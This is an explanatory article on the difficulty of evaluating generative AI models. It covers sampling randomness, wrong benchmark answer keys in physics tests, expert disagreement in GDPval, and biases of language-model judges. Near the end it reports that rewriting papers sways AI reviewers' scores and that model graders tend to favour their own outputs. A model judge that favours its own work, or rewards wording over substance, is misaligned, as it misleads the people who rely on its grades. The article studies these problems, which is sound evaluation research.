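# Why generative AI models are hard to evaluate: missing ground truth, output randomness, training cost and opacity

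## Why generated output is hard to grade

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from very many examples. The best known are language models, which take in and produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, regulators and customers judge these models mostly by setting them tasks and scoring the results. Companies and governments rely partly on these scores in decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act also gives standard tests a role, for instance in deciding which models pose systemic risks.

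Older kinds of AI are easier to score. A spam filter is a classifier: it reads an email and returns one of a fixed set of labels, here spam or not spam. To test one, an engineer collects emails, asks people to label them, runs the filter and compares. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of an online course, sorts the outcomes into four groups. True positives (TP) are spam emails that the filter sends to the spam folder, and true negatives (TN) are legitimate emails that it leaves in the inbox. False positives (FP) are legitimate emails that land in the spam folder, and false negatives (FN) are spam that reaches the inbox. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct:

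accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Suppose 1,000 emails include 300 spam messages. A spam filter catches 270 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 700 legitimate emails. That gives 270 true positives, 30 false negatives, 20 false positives and 680 true negatives, so accuracy is 950/1,000, or 95%.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure. If only 1% of emails are spam, a filter that lets everything through is 99% accurate but catches no spam, a problem Google warns about in the same course. People also mislabel emails. But as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, testers who agree on the labels and the formula will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions.

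To use the same recipe on a language model's summary of one of those emails, the engineer would write the correct summary beforehand and count how often the model's version matches it. Suppose the prepared summary of a landlord's email is "The lift is out of service on Tuesday morning." A model that writes "No elevator before noon Tuesday" has the facts right but fails the comparison. Counting shared words instead is worse, because a wrong summary can score higher than a correct one. The model's summary shares only one of the nine prepared words, while "The lift is out of service on Thursday morning" shares eight and would leave a tenant in a wheelchair stranded on Tuesday.

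Longer outputs are also hard to grade because they can be good in one respect and bad in another. Raschka imagines three responses to a request to summarise a technical report in three bullet points. One is accurate but leaves out the report's main limitation. Another covers every result but uses five bullets. The third is concise and well organised but gets a number wrong. Ranking them requires deciding how much each fault matters. An average over several criteria can hide a fatal fault, but good style should not be enough for a summary to pass if its central claim is false.

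Some generated output avoids these grading problems. A language model can answer a multiple-choice question with a letter or a sum with a number, and it can write a program that other software can test. Free-form answers are hard to grade because of how the model generates them.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, which is set during training. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the network gives higher probability to the text that occurs. Later stages adjust them again using worked examples, human feedback, or rewards for answers that software can verify. The whole process, carried out once, is called a training run. The weights then stay fixed, even when the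 model answers questions.

The model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, "encoded" might become the three tokens "en", "code" and "d" (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). The network calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The network then scores every token again, given the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit.

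The formula contains a setting called temperature, written T, which controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the two exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 the division doubles the scores to 4 and 2, the exponentials become 54.6 and 7.39, and the split widens to 88% and 12%. Lower temperatures favour the leading token still more. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

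Small amounts of randomness at each step can make two outputs unlikely to match. Suppose a summary contains ten points at which the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 73% and 27%, and every other token is certain. Two attempts agree at any one of those points with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, and at all ten less than 1% of the time. Even at the lower temperature, where the probabilities are 88% and 12%, they agree at all ten only about 9% of the time.

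Dobriban defines a generative model as a learned probability distribution from which one can draw an output for a given input. The spam filter formally fits this definition, since classification is the special case where the possible outputs are the classes. But the filter has only two possible outputs, whereas a 50-token summary from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000 to the power of 50 possible sequences, a number with 235 digits. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but there are still far too many acceptable ones to list.

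A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities of what is likely to come next, and no step checks whether the result is true. Dobriban stresses that this sampling does not guarantee correctness. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but the model may still give the same wrong answer each time.

### The parts of a test

Researchers usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task typically comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers supply as correct. Eriksson and colleagues note that researchers also call this the ground truth. A reference answer can be wrong, so ground truth here means the result that is actually correct.

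A grader decides whether an output is acceptable. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares three kinds of grader. Code checks answers quickly, cheaply and consistently, but it may reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Human experts can recognise such an answer, but they are slow and expensive. A second language model, called a model judge, can grade free-form text at scale, but its verdicts can vary between readings and need checking against human ones. Human graders are imperfect too, and Raschka notes that they may read the same criteria differently, miss a technical error, or favour a familiar style of writing.

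A run, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one attempt by a model at one task. It uses a finished model and may take seconds, whereas a training run creates the model and can take months.

The last term is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer from its training data, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new questions. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to inspect.

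### Four assumptions of ordinary testing

Engineers testing a spam filter or a payroll program assume that they know the right answer, that the same input will give the same output, that someone else could repeat the experiment, and that they can trace the cause of a failure. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) had trouble with the first two assumptions while studying how people use in-car assistants and image generators. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, they write that standard measures such as error rates require consistent behaviour and clear criteria of success, which generative systems often lack. The other two assumptions are also harder to meet with generative models. Later sections examine each of the four problems through two cases from 2025 and 2026.

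Many tasks people give language models have no single right answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, describes open-ended tests as ones with many possible correct responses. Graders then use a rubric, a written set of criteria for each level of quality, but experts may still disagree about whether, say, a research report is complete. Even when a question has one right answer, the benchmark's makers may have got it wrong or failed to foresee a better one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better, but failed the flight-booking task as the test defined success. Even if everyone accepts a score, the test may lack construct validity, meaning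 that it doesn't measure the ability the tester wants to measure.

Generative models draw tokens at random, so a single run is only a sample of what a model might do. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, two testers who each try it once will disagree half the time. At a 90% success rate, they will still disagree 18% of the time. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness, partly because of how providers group users' requests for processing. The answer also depends on the instructions a company places before the user's question, the length limit and the model version. Two published scores for what looks like the same model may therefore come from quite different conditions.

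Checking a result about a language model would often require training the model again with one thing changed. For example, to find out how much of a model's test score comes from memorising leaked questions, a tester would train a second model without those questions and compare the two. Few can afford to do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Pre-training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The report describes independent replication as prohibitively expensive, so most testers have only the existing model and cannot tell what a second training run would have produced.

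Errors in a generative model's output are hard to trace to their cause. When a payroll program pays someone twice, a programmer can step through the code to the faulty line. A language model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers acting together, so no line of code contains the mistake. The fault may also lie outside the network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists bugs in the software that runs the model, wrongly formatted conversations and compressed weights among the things that can degrade answers, and warns that overall scores may not reveal them. Park and colleagues caution that researchers may also make the opposite mistake and blame a product's screen design for random variation in the model.

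### Two kinds of opacity

People often call AI models opaque, or "black boxes". They may mean that outsiders cannot see the system, or that nobody, including its developers, can easily understand the computation inside it.

*How the machine thinks* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy (which training can remedy), and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A machine-learned spam filter, one of the article's examples, can be as opaque as a chatbot, but a tester can still count its mistakes against a list of labels. For a free-form answer there may be no such list, so it matters more that the tester can't see how the model arrived at it.

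Developers vary in how much they disclose about their models. According to Dobriban, users of the most powerful commercial models can submit an input and observe the output, and occasionally see the probability the model gave that output. Companies usually say little about their training data, which makes contamination hard for outsiders to check. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that withholding this information can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. Other developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can examine in full.

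Publishing a model's weights does little to explain why it gave a particular answer. The network spreads what it has learned across many units, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain these internal workings, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its techniques as dependent on major simplifying assumptions and sometimes misleading. A law could require a company to disclose its training data or test results, but the company could not provide an explanation that its own engineers do not have.

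## Physics questions with wrong answer keys

Leading language models have scored far below expert physicists on several benchmarks of physics problems with definite final answers, yet physicists who use these models at work report that they are strong. Such problems should be easy to grade, since the grader only has to compare one number or formula with another. However, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), by a team led from Yale University, found that faulty questions, reference answers and graders had caused most of the failures it re-examined.

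The team studied six benchmarks. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems. The paper calls these three "public-source" benchmarks because they draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of condensed matter such as solids and liquids, and the problems in CritPt resemble small research projects.

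OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every question four times, and a model's score was its average share of correct answers. CritPt's official answers are private, so the team instead took the original scores for it from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hosts the CritPt leaderboard.

Physics faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, audited questions in their own subfields. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question and repaired it where possible. On the other four benchmarks, PhD students reviewed 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and the team removed the defective ones without trying to repair them.

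### Who was at fault

Reviewers gave each case one label. A model error meant the question was sound, the reference answer was correct and the model was wrong. A grader error meant the model was right but the grader rejected its answer. A benchmark error meant the question or its reference answer was defective, for instance because the question left out a necessary assumption. Reviewers checked for benchmark errors first, so a defective question never counted against the model, even if the model also made a mistake.

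One PHYBench question describes three identical balls touching one another on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball sits on top and pushes the others apart. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension T in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered

T = P/(3√6)

and the reference answer was

T = √6P/18.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), which is √6P/18. Both formulas give a tension of about 0.136 times the weight of a ball, but PHYBench's grader gave the model zero.

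That grader is a rule-based program called Expression Edit Distance. It compares the structure of two formulas and can give partial credit for a near miss. *PHYBench* (2025), the paper that introduced it, warned that it might be too generous because it ignores mistakes in the working and does not check whether a formula has the right physical units. The rope question shows that it can also be far too strict. The rule-based grader in PRISM-Physics was also too strict. In a problem about a diver slowing down in water, the model wrote an exponent as −bx/m where the reference answer had the equivalent −(b/m)x. The rest of its answer also matched, but it got no credit.

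Some reference answers were wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and therefore the ratio can't be either. The reviewer traced the error to the last line of arithmetic and agreed with the model's answer, 2 − √2.

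Other questions had no single answer. A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three times to choose from, but gave no distance or speed. The model replied that the information was insufficient. The reference answer was 33 nanoseconds, so the model lost credit for a correct response, and a random guess would have had a one-in-three chance of earning it. A CritPt question asked for an energy to three decimal places without specifying which of two common conventions to use for a particle's spin. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

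On the three public-source benchmarks, reviewers attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and the other four to the model. On HLE-Physics, they attributed eight of 98 failures to the model.

### What raised the scores

The team then retested the models on the remaining questions. Each arrow in the table points from the original figure to the corrected one.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
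|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.6% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

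Similar-looking rises in this table have different causes. Multiplying each score by the number of questions helps to separate them.

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol originally earned credit for the equivalent of 95.5 out of 202 questions. After the audit, it earned credit for about 91.2 out of 116. Its total credit fell slightly, but its percentage rose because the team had removed 86 questions. Removing questions also caused the smaller rise on UGPhysics, where the model went from 83 correct out of 100 to 75.5 out of 82.

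On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 30.5 correct out of 50 to about 42.7 out of 49. The team removed only one question and used the same grader before and after the revision, so nearly all of the gain came from the 29 questions that specialists repaired. One of these asked which of four statements about the Ising model, a standard simplified description of a magnet, were true. The question did not give the number of dimensions, which affects the answer. The specialist added this and other missing details, and changed the reference answer from two true statements to three.

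On PHYBench, the model went from 26.5 correct out of 100 to 78.5 out of 87. Removing 13 questions could have raised its score to about 30% at most. Most of the remaining 60-point gain came from replacing the rule-based grader with a model judge, which can recognise that two formulas are equal. Regrading also explains most of the rise on PRISM-Physics, from 13 correct out of 100 to 70 out of 74. Model judges make mistakes too, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge, but reviewers found only four grader errors among 98 failures on HLE-Physics, which had used a model judge from the start. They found 40 among 56 failures on PHYBench and 48 among 74 on PRISM-Physics.

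The cause of the rise on CritPt is less certain. Specialists were available for only 56 of the 70 challenges. GPT-5.6-Sol had originally earned credit equivalent to 22.6 challenges, so its original score on those 56 could have been at most about 40%. In the Yale team's test, the model scored 82.6% on the original versions of the same 56. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two added only about five points. The team concludes that most of the gap came from differences in evaluation, which is consistent with the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

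But the team could not see which answers the official grader had rejected. It also used new runs, in which GPT-5.6-Sol had software tools, and new reference answers, each worked out by one specialist. Anthropic's results offer some support. The company obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems, and a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic's model, questions and judge all differed from Yale's, so the results are not directly comparable.

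### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, CritPt's challenges received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, yet the Yale specialists found defects in 21 of the 56 they checked. Many of these questions come from the edge of a narrow field, where few people can spot a missing assumption.

The way the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose questions probably made wrong answer keys more common. They tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This was meant to keep the test hard, and OpenAI's best model scored only 8% in early 2025. But if the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and stays in.

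Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People had already checked the labels of 50,000 of its images again, and about 11.1% were wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the collection and kept only the 1,892 images that every one of them got wrong. Among these, 61% had a wrong label. The relationship is

share wrong among survivors = (share wrong overall × share of wrong labels that survive) / share of all images that survive.

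The remaining images made up 3.8% of the collection, which implies that about 21% of the mislabelled images remained, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

Photographs differ from physics problems, and selecting for difficulty does not always fill a benchmark with errors. ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, had about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself. After the selection, its makers had people pick out clear images of single objects. Wrong labels also do not always change scores much. When Guo rescored about half of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark with corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by one percentage point. There is more direct evidence of a problem in Humanity's Last Exam. In a 2025 audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, the research group FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers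 were likely wrong.

### The answers that reviewers did not check

To reduce the experts' work, Ansari and colleagues had them review only the questions from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one on the other two. Nobody checked whether it deserved the credit it received on the remaining 252 questions.

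Removing only the defective questions that a model failed biases its corrected score upwards. Suppose a benchmark has 60 sound questions and 40 with wrong reference answers. A model solves 48 of the sound ones and matches the wrong reference answer on ten of the others, so it scores 58%. Removing all 40 defective questions would give it 48 out of 60, or 80%. Removing only the 30 that it failed gives it 58 out of 70, or 83%, because its ten wrong answers still count as right.

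Specialists reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark, so it gives an idea of how many defects an audit of failures alone can miss. They found defects in 30 of the 50 questions. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol had earned credit at least once in four runs on 36 questions and failed the other 14. At least 16 defective questions had therefore earned the model some credit, and such an audit would have missed them. The credited answers were not necessarily all wrong, because a model can guess which convention an author had in mind.

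The corrected scores also depend heavily on the benchmark-error label, because questions with that label on these four benchmarks were dropped from the test. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and gave the same label in 140 cases, or 71%. A third reviewer settled the other 56. In 34 of those, the disagreement was about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and neither label counts against the model. The remaining 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake. Even if the third reviewer had blamed the model in all 22, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%.

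Disagreements between reviewers affect the scores more than the overall division of blame. On 13 HLE-Physics questions, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. If the team removed all 13 but should have counted them as failures, GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected score would be about 71% instead of 79%. Reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have swayed both members of a pair the same way.

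Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the original and corrected scores come from different sets of questions, and that repairs involve judgement. They reply that the model often solved a problem correctly when the reference answer was wrong, so the removed questions are not just ones it couldn't solve. The examples support this, and the finding that few of the original failures were physics mistakes looks sound. The exact corrected percentages are less reliable, except perhaps on CMT-Benchmark, where the team kept almost every question.

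Some mistakes were clearly the model's. One HLE-Physics problem requires adding three numbers, called symmetry factors, from a calculation in quantum field theory. In all four runs, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In other cases, it overlooked a possibility the question allowed or applied a published result whose conditions were not met.

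A score on these benchmarks also measures performance only on problems with a known final answer. The team tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents had not fully solved any when the paper appeared.

### Whether the rankings survive

A benchmark with unreliable scores could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), has argued that benchmarks are best at ranking models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that a model's accuracy often changes even between similar datasets, while the ranking of models tends to stay the same.

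The best evidence comes from image classifiers. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a retest of ImageNet with fresh images, in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models barely changed. Hardt's group built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size and number of categories. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when the group trained well-known classifier designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. It also reports a proof that noisy labels need not prevent reliable rankings.

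For example, suppose a test offers two choices per question, and a random 20% of its reference answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, with 72 points from questions where it and the reference answer are both right and 2 points from questions where both are wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. Both scores fall, but the better model stays ahead because the errors affect both models alike.

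PHYBench's grader affected some models more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 percentage points, but after the correction GPT-5.6-Sol led by 0.3 points. Apparently GPT-5.6-Sol more often wrote correct formulas in a form that the grader could not match. The top model also changed on UGPhysics, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was originally first by 3.5 points but ended up 1.2 points behind GPT-5.6-Sol. On the other four benchmarks, the ranking of the three models did not change.

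The two changes of leader are weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is the better model. On the corrected PHYBench, it got 314 of 348 runs right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 313. On UGPhysics, the counts were 302 and 298 out of 328. The corrections also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol because the team looked for defects only among the questions it failed. The team removed the defective ones even if Gemini 3.1 Pro had earned credit on them, and any defective questions that only Gemini 3.1 Pro failed stayed in the test.

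CMT-Benchmark does not have this problem, but the repairs changed its ranking too when the team included Kimi K3, a model with published weights. Kimi K3 was originally first with 61.5%, half a point ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol, which is a difference of one run in 200. After the repairs, it was third of four. Larger gaps were more stable. On CritPt, Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind the other two leading models both before and after the repairs.

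Hardt does not expect rankings of language models to be as stable as those of image classifiers in the ImageNet years. Those classifiers learned from the same training images, but language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed text, so a weaker model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar tasks. Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same practice material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version that needs no separate training data. Model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, had differed but became much more similar afterwards. This method corrects for unequal preparation, but it would not fix a wrong reference answer.

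Errors in a benchmark matter most when models' scores are close. Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of neighbouring systems in the top ten on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the program tests that grade them. With the best physics scores now around 90%, Ansari and colleagues call for harder, expert-checked questions. Finding those experts will be difficult, since even a team that included 12 physics faculty advisers could not cover all 70 CritPt challenges.

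## Professional work with no single right answer

Two accountants can write different reports on the same company, and both reports can be good, so nobody could write down one correct version in advance, as the makers of the physics benchmarks tried to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which OpenAI gives a model a professional's task and someone else in the same profession judges whether the model's work or the professional's is better. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces.

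### Drawing tasks from occupations

The team began with nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance and health care. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. To identify these, the team had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label the tasks in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

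Experts with an average of 14 years in these occupations then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet or other product the expert made in response. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. The results below come from those 220.

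Another expert in the occupation graded the work, using the request and the files to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The experts could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

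Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as or better than the professional's. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons.

### How often the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable is

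agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their two numbers. Experts who pick opposite winners score 0, and a tie against a win scores 0.5. The average across all pairs was 70.8%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Two people who toss coins instead of reading the work will pick the same winner half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between graders, corrects for this:

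kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 71% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.42. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the experts achieved 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The 50% figure for chance agreement is an assumption. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, which they considered less suitable for scores that include ties, and chance agreement depends on how unevenly the verdicts are split. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two graders who ignored the work and picked the model at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 0.125² + 0.875², or 78%, of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on weaker models, which they attributed to those models' work being easier to tell from a professional's.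 That may be right, but the uneven verdicts would have raised agreement even if the experts were no better at judging those models. If chance agreement across all the models was 55% instead of 50%, kappa would fall to 0.36.

### What a win rate means when experts disagree

Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% could arise in two very different ways. The experts might all agree that the model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks and lost on the rest, or they might split almost evenly on every task. Apart from ties, two experts would always agree in the first case and agree about half the time in the second. The measured agreement of 71% lies between them. The score is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen expert, looking at a randomly chosen task, will not prefer the professional's version.

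If one deliverable really is better and the disagreements are mistakes, they pull scores towards 50%. Suppose every expert identifies the better deliverable with the same probability a, and there are no ties. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, which gives a of about 82%. A model whose work is truly better on a share q of tasks would then have a measured win rate of

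0.82q + 0.18(1 − q).

If experts prefer the worse deliverable 18% of the time, GPT-5's win rate of 39% means that its work was actually better on about 33% of tasks. But experts probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is much worse. If their error rate were always 18%, even a model that was worse on every task would win 18% of the time, and GPT-4o won only 12.5%.

OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's work. If the 61% of comparisons that GPT-5 didn't win were all losses, reversing 23% of them would raise its win rate from 39% to about 53%. However, OpenAI rechecked only the losses, and new experts would presumably have reversed some of the wins too. If they had also reversed 23% of the wins, the win rate would be 44%.

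A win rate also treats all losses alike. The most common rating for GPT-5's losing work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

### Using a model as the judge

OpenAI also built a faster and cheaper automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Again assuming 50% chance agreement, its kappa is about 0.31. By the simple calculation above, it would identify the better deliverable about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for instance because they required internet access.

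Jizhou Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) includes the full instructions for another kind of model judge, which reviews papers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The model is told to act as an experienced reviewer and receives the paper's text without its authors' names. It is also told that most submissions are not accepted, so it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores.

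The prompt also includes the conference's own review form as a rubric. The model scores presentation, informativeness and soundness from 1 to 3, using the form's description of each level. A soundness score of 1, for example, means significant concerns that do not look easy to fix. The model then describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and rates the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). It repeats the scores in a fixed format on the last line so that ordinary software can collect them.

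The model's critique becomes part of the input from which it generates the rating, but the rating doesn't have to follow from the critique. Guo describes a case where four models all noticed the same mismatch between a prize-winning paper's abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

Judges that compare two answers can favour one because of its position. Testers can detect this by swapping the answers and asking again. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first both times, its verdict depends on the order. A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. Judges can also favour longer answers. This is harder to test because a longer answer may be more complete, so testers have to lengthen an answer without adding information. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) traces both findings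 to work from 2023, and Guo cites controlled experiments from 2025 that found them again.

Wording also affects the scores that AI reviewers give. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026) found that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores, a practice it calls "paper laundering". *Style over Substance?* (Vasu, Joshi et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to reword papers from a sample of 504 and found that confident phrasing raises AI reviewers' scores. Confident prose may sway human readers too, but an author can try hundreds of versions on a model at little cost.

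Judges may prefer work in their own style. OpenAI's grader agreed less with human experts when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models, which the team attributes to models' known tendency to favour their own responses. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a more extreme gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own first-round projects an average of 54%, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 2% and GPT-6 Sol gave them 0%. Favouritism may explain this gap, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were also the two strictest graders overall, and a weak model may fail to see the faults in its own work.

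Judges differ widely in severity even when they have no stake in the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several AI reviewers rated the same 150 conference papers. A Claude Haiku model rated 7% of them weak accept or better, while a Gemini Flash model rated 96% that highly. The conference whose standards they were applying had accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions that year.

Replacing a judge with a newer version can also change how harshly it scores. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released seven months apart, review 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions. Opus 4.6 placed 62% of them on the accept side, and the newer Opus 5.5 placed 10% there. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. To find out why, Guo removed the scores from the critiques, swapped the critiques between versions and had each version rate them. On a set of 79 papers,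 the newer critiques alone lowered the share of acceptances by 35 percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced the same 35-point drop when it rated the critiques, so a judge's preference for its own writing does not explain the drop. Harsh wording explains part of it, since the drop shrank to 24 points after another model rewrote every critique in neutral language. The newer version also found more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for the older one.

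### The same paper reviewed ten times

A model used as a judge can also score the same work differently from one run to the next. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026), had language models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study, GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, giving 56.5% of the papers identical scores in all ten reviews (the headline mislabels this figure as drift). For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was a little over 30%.

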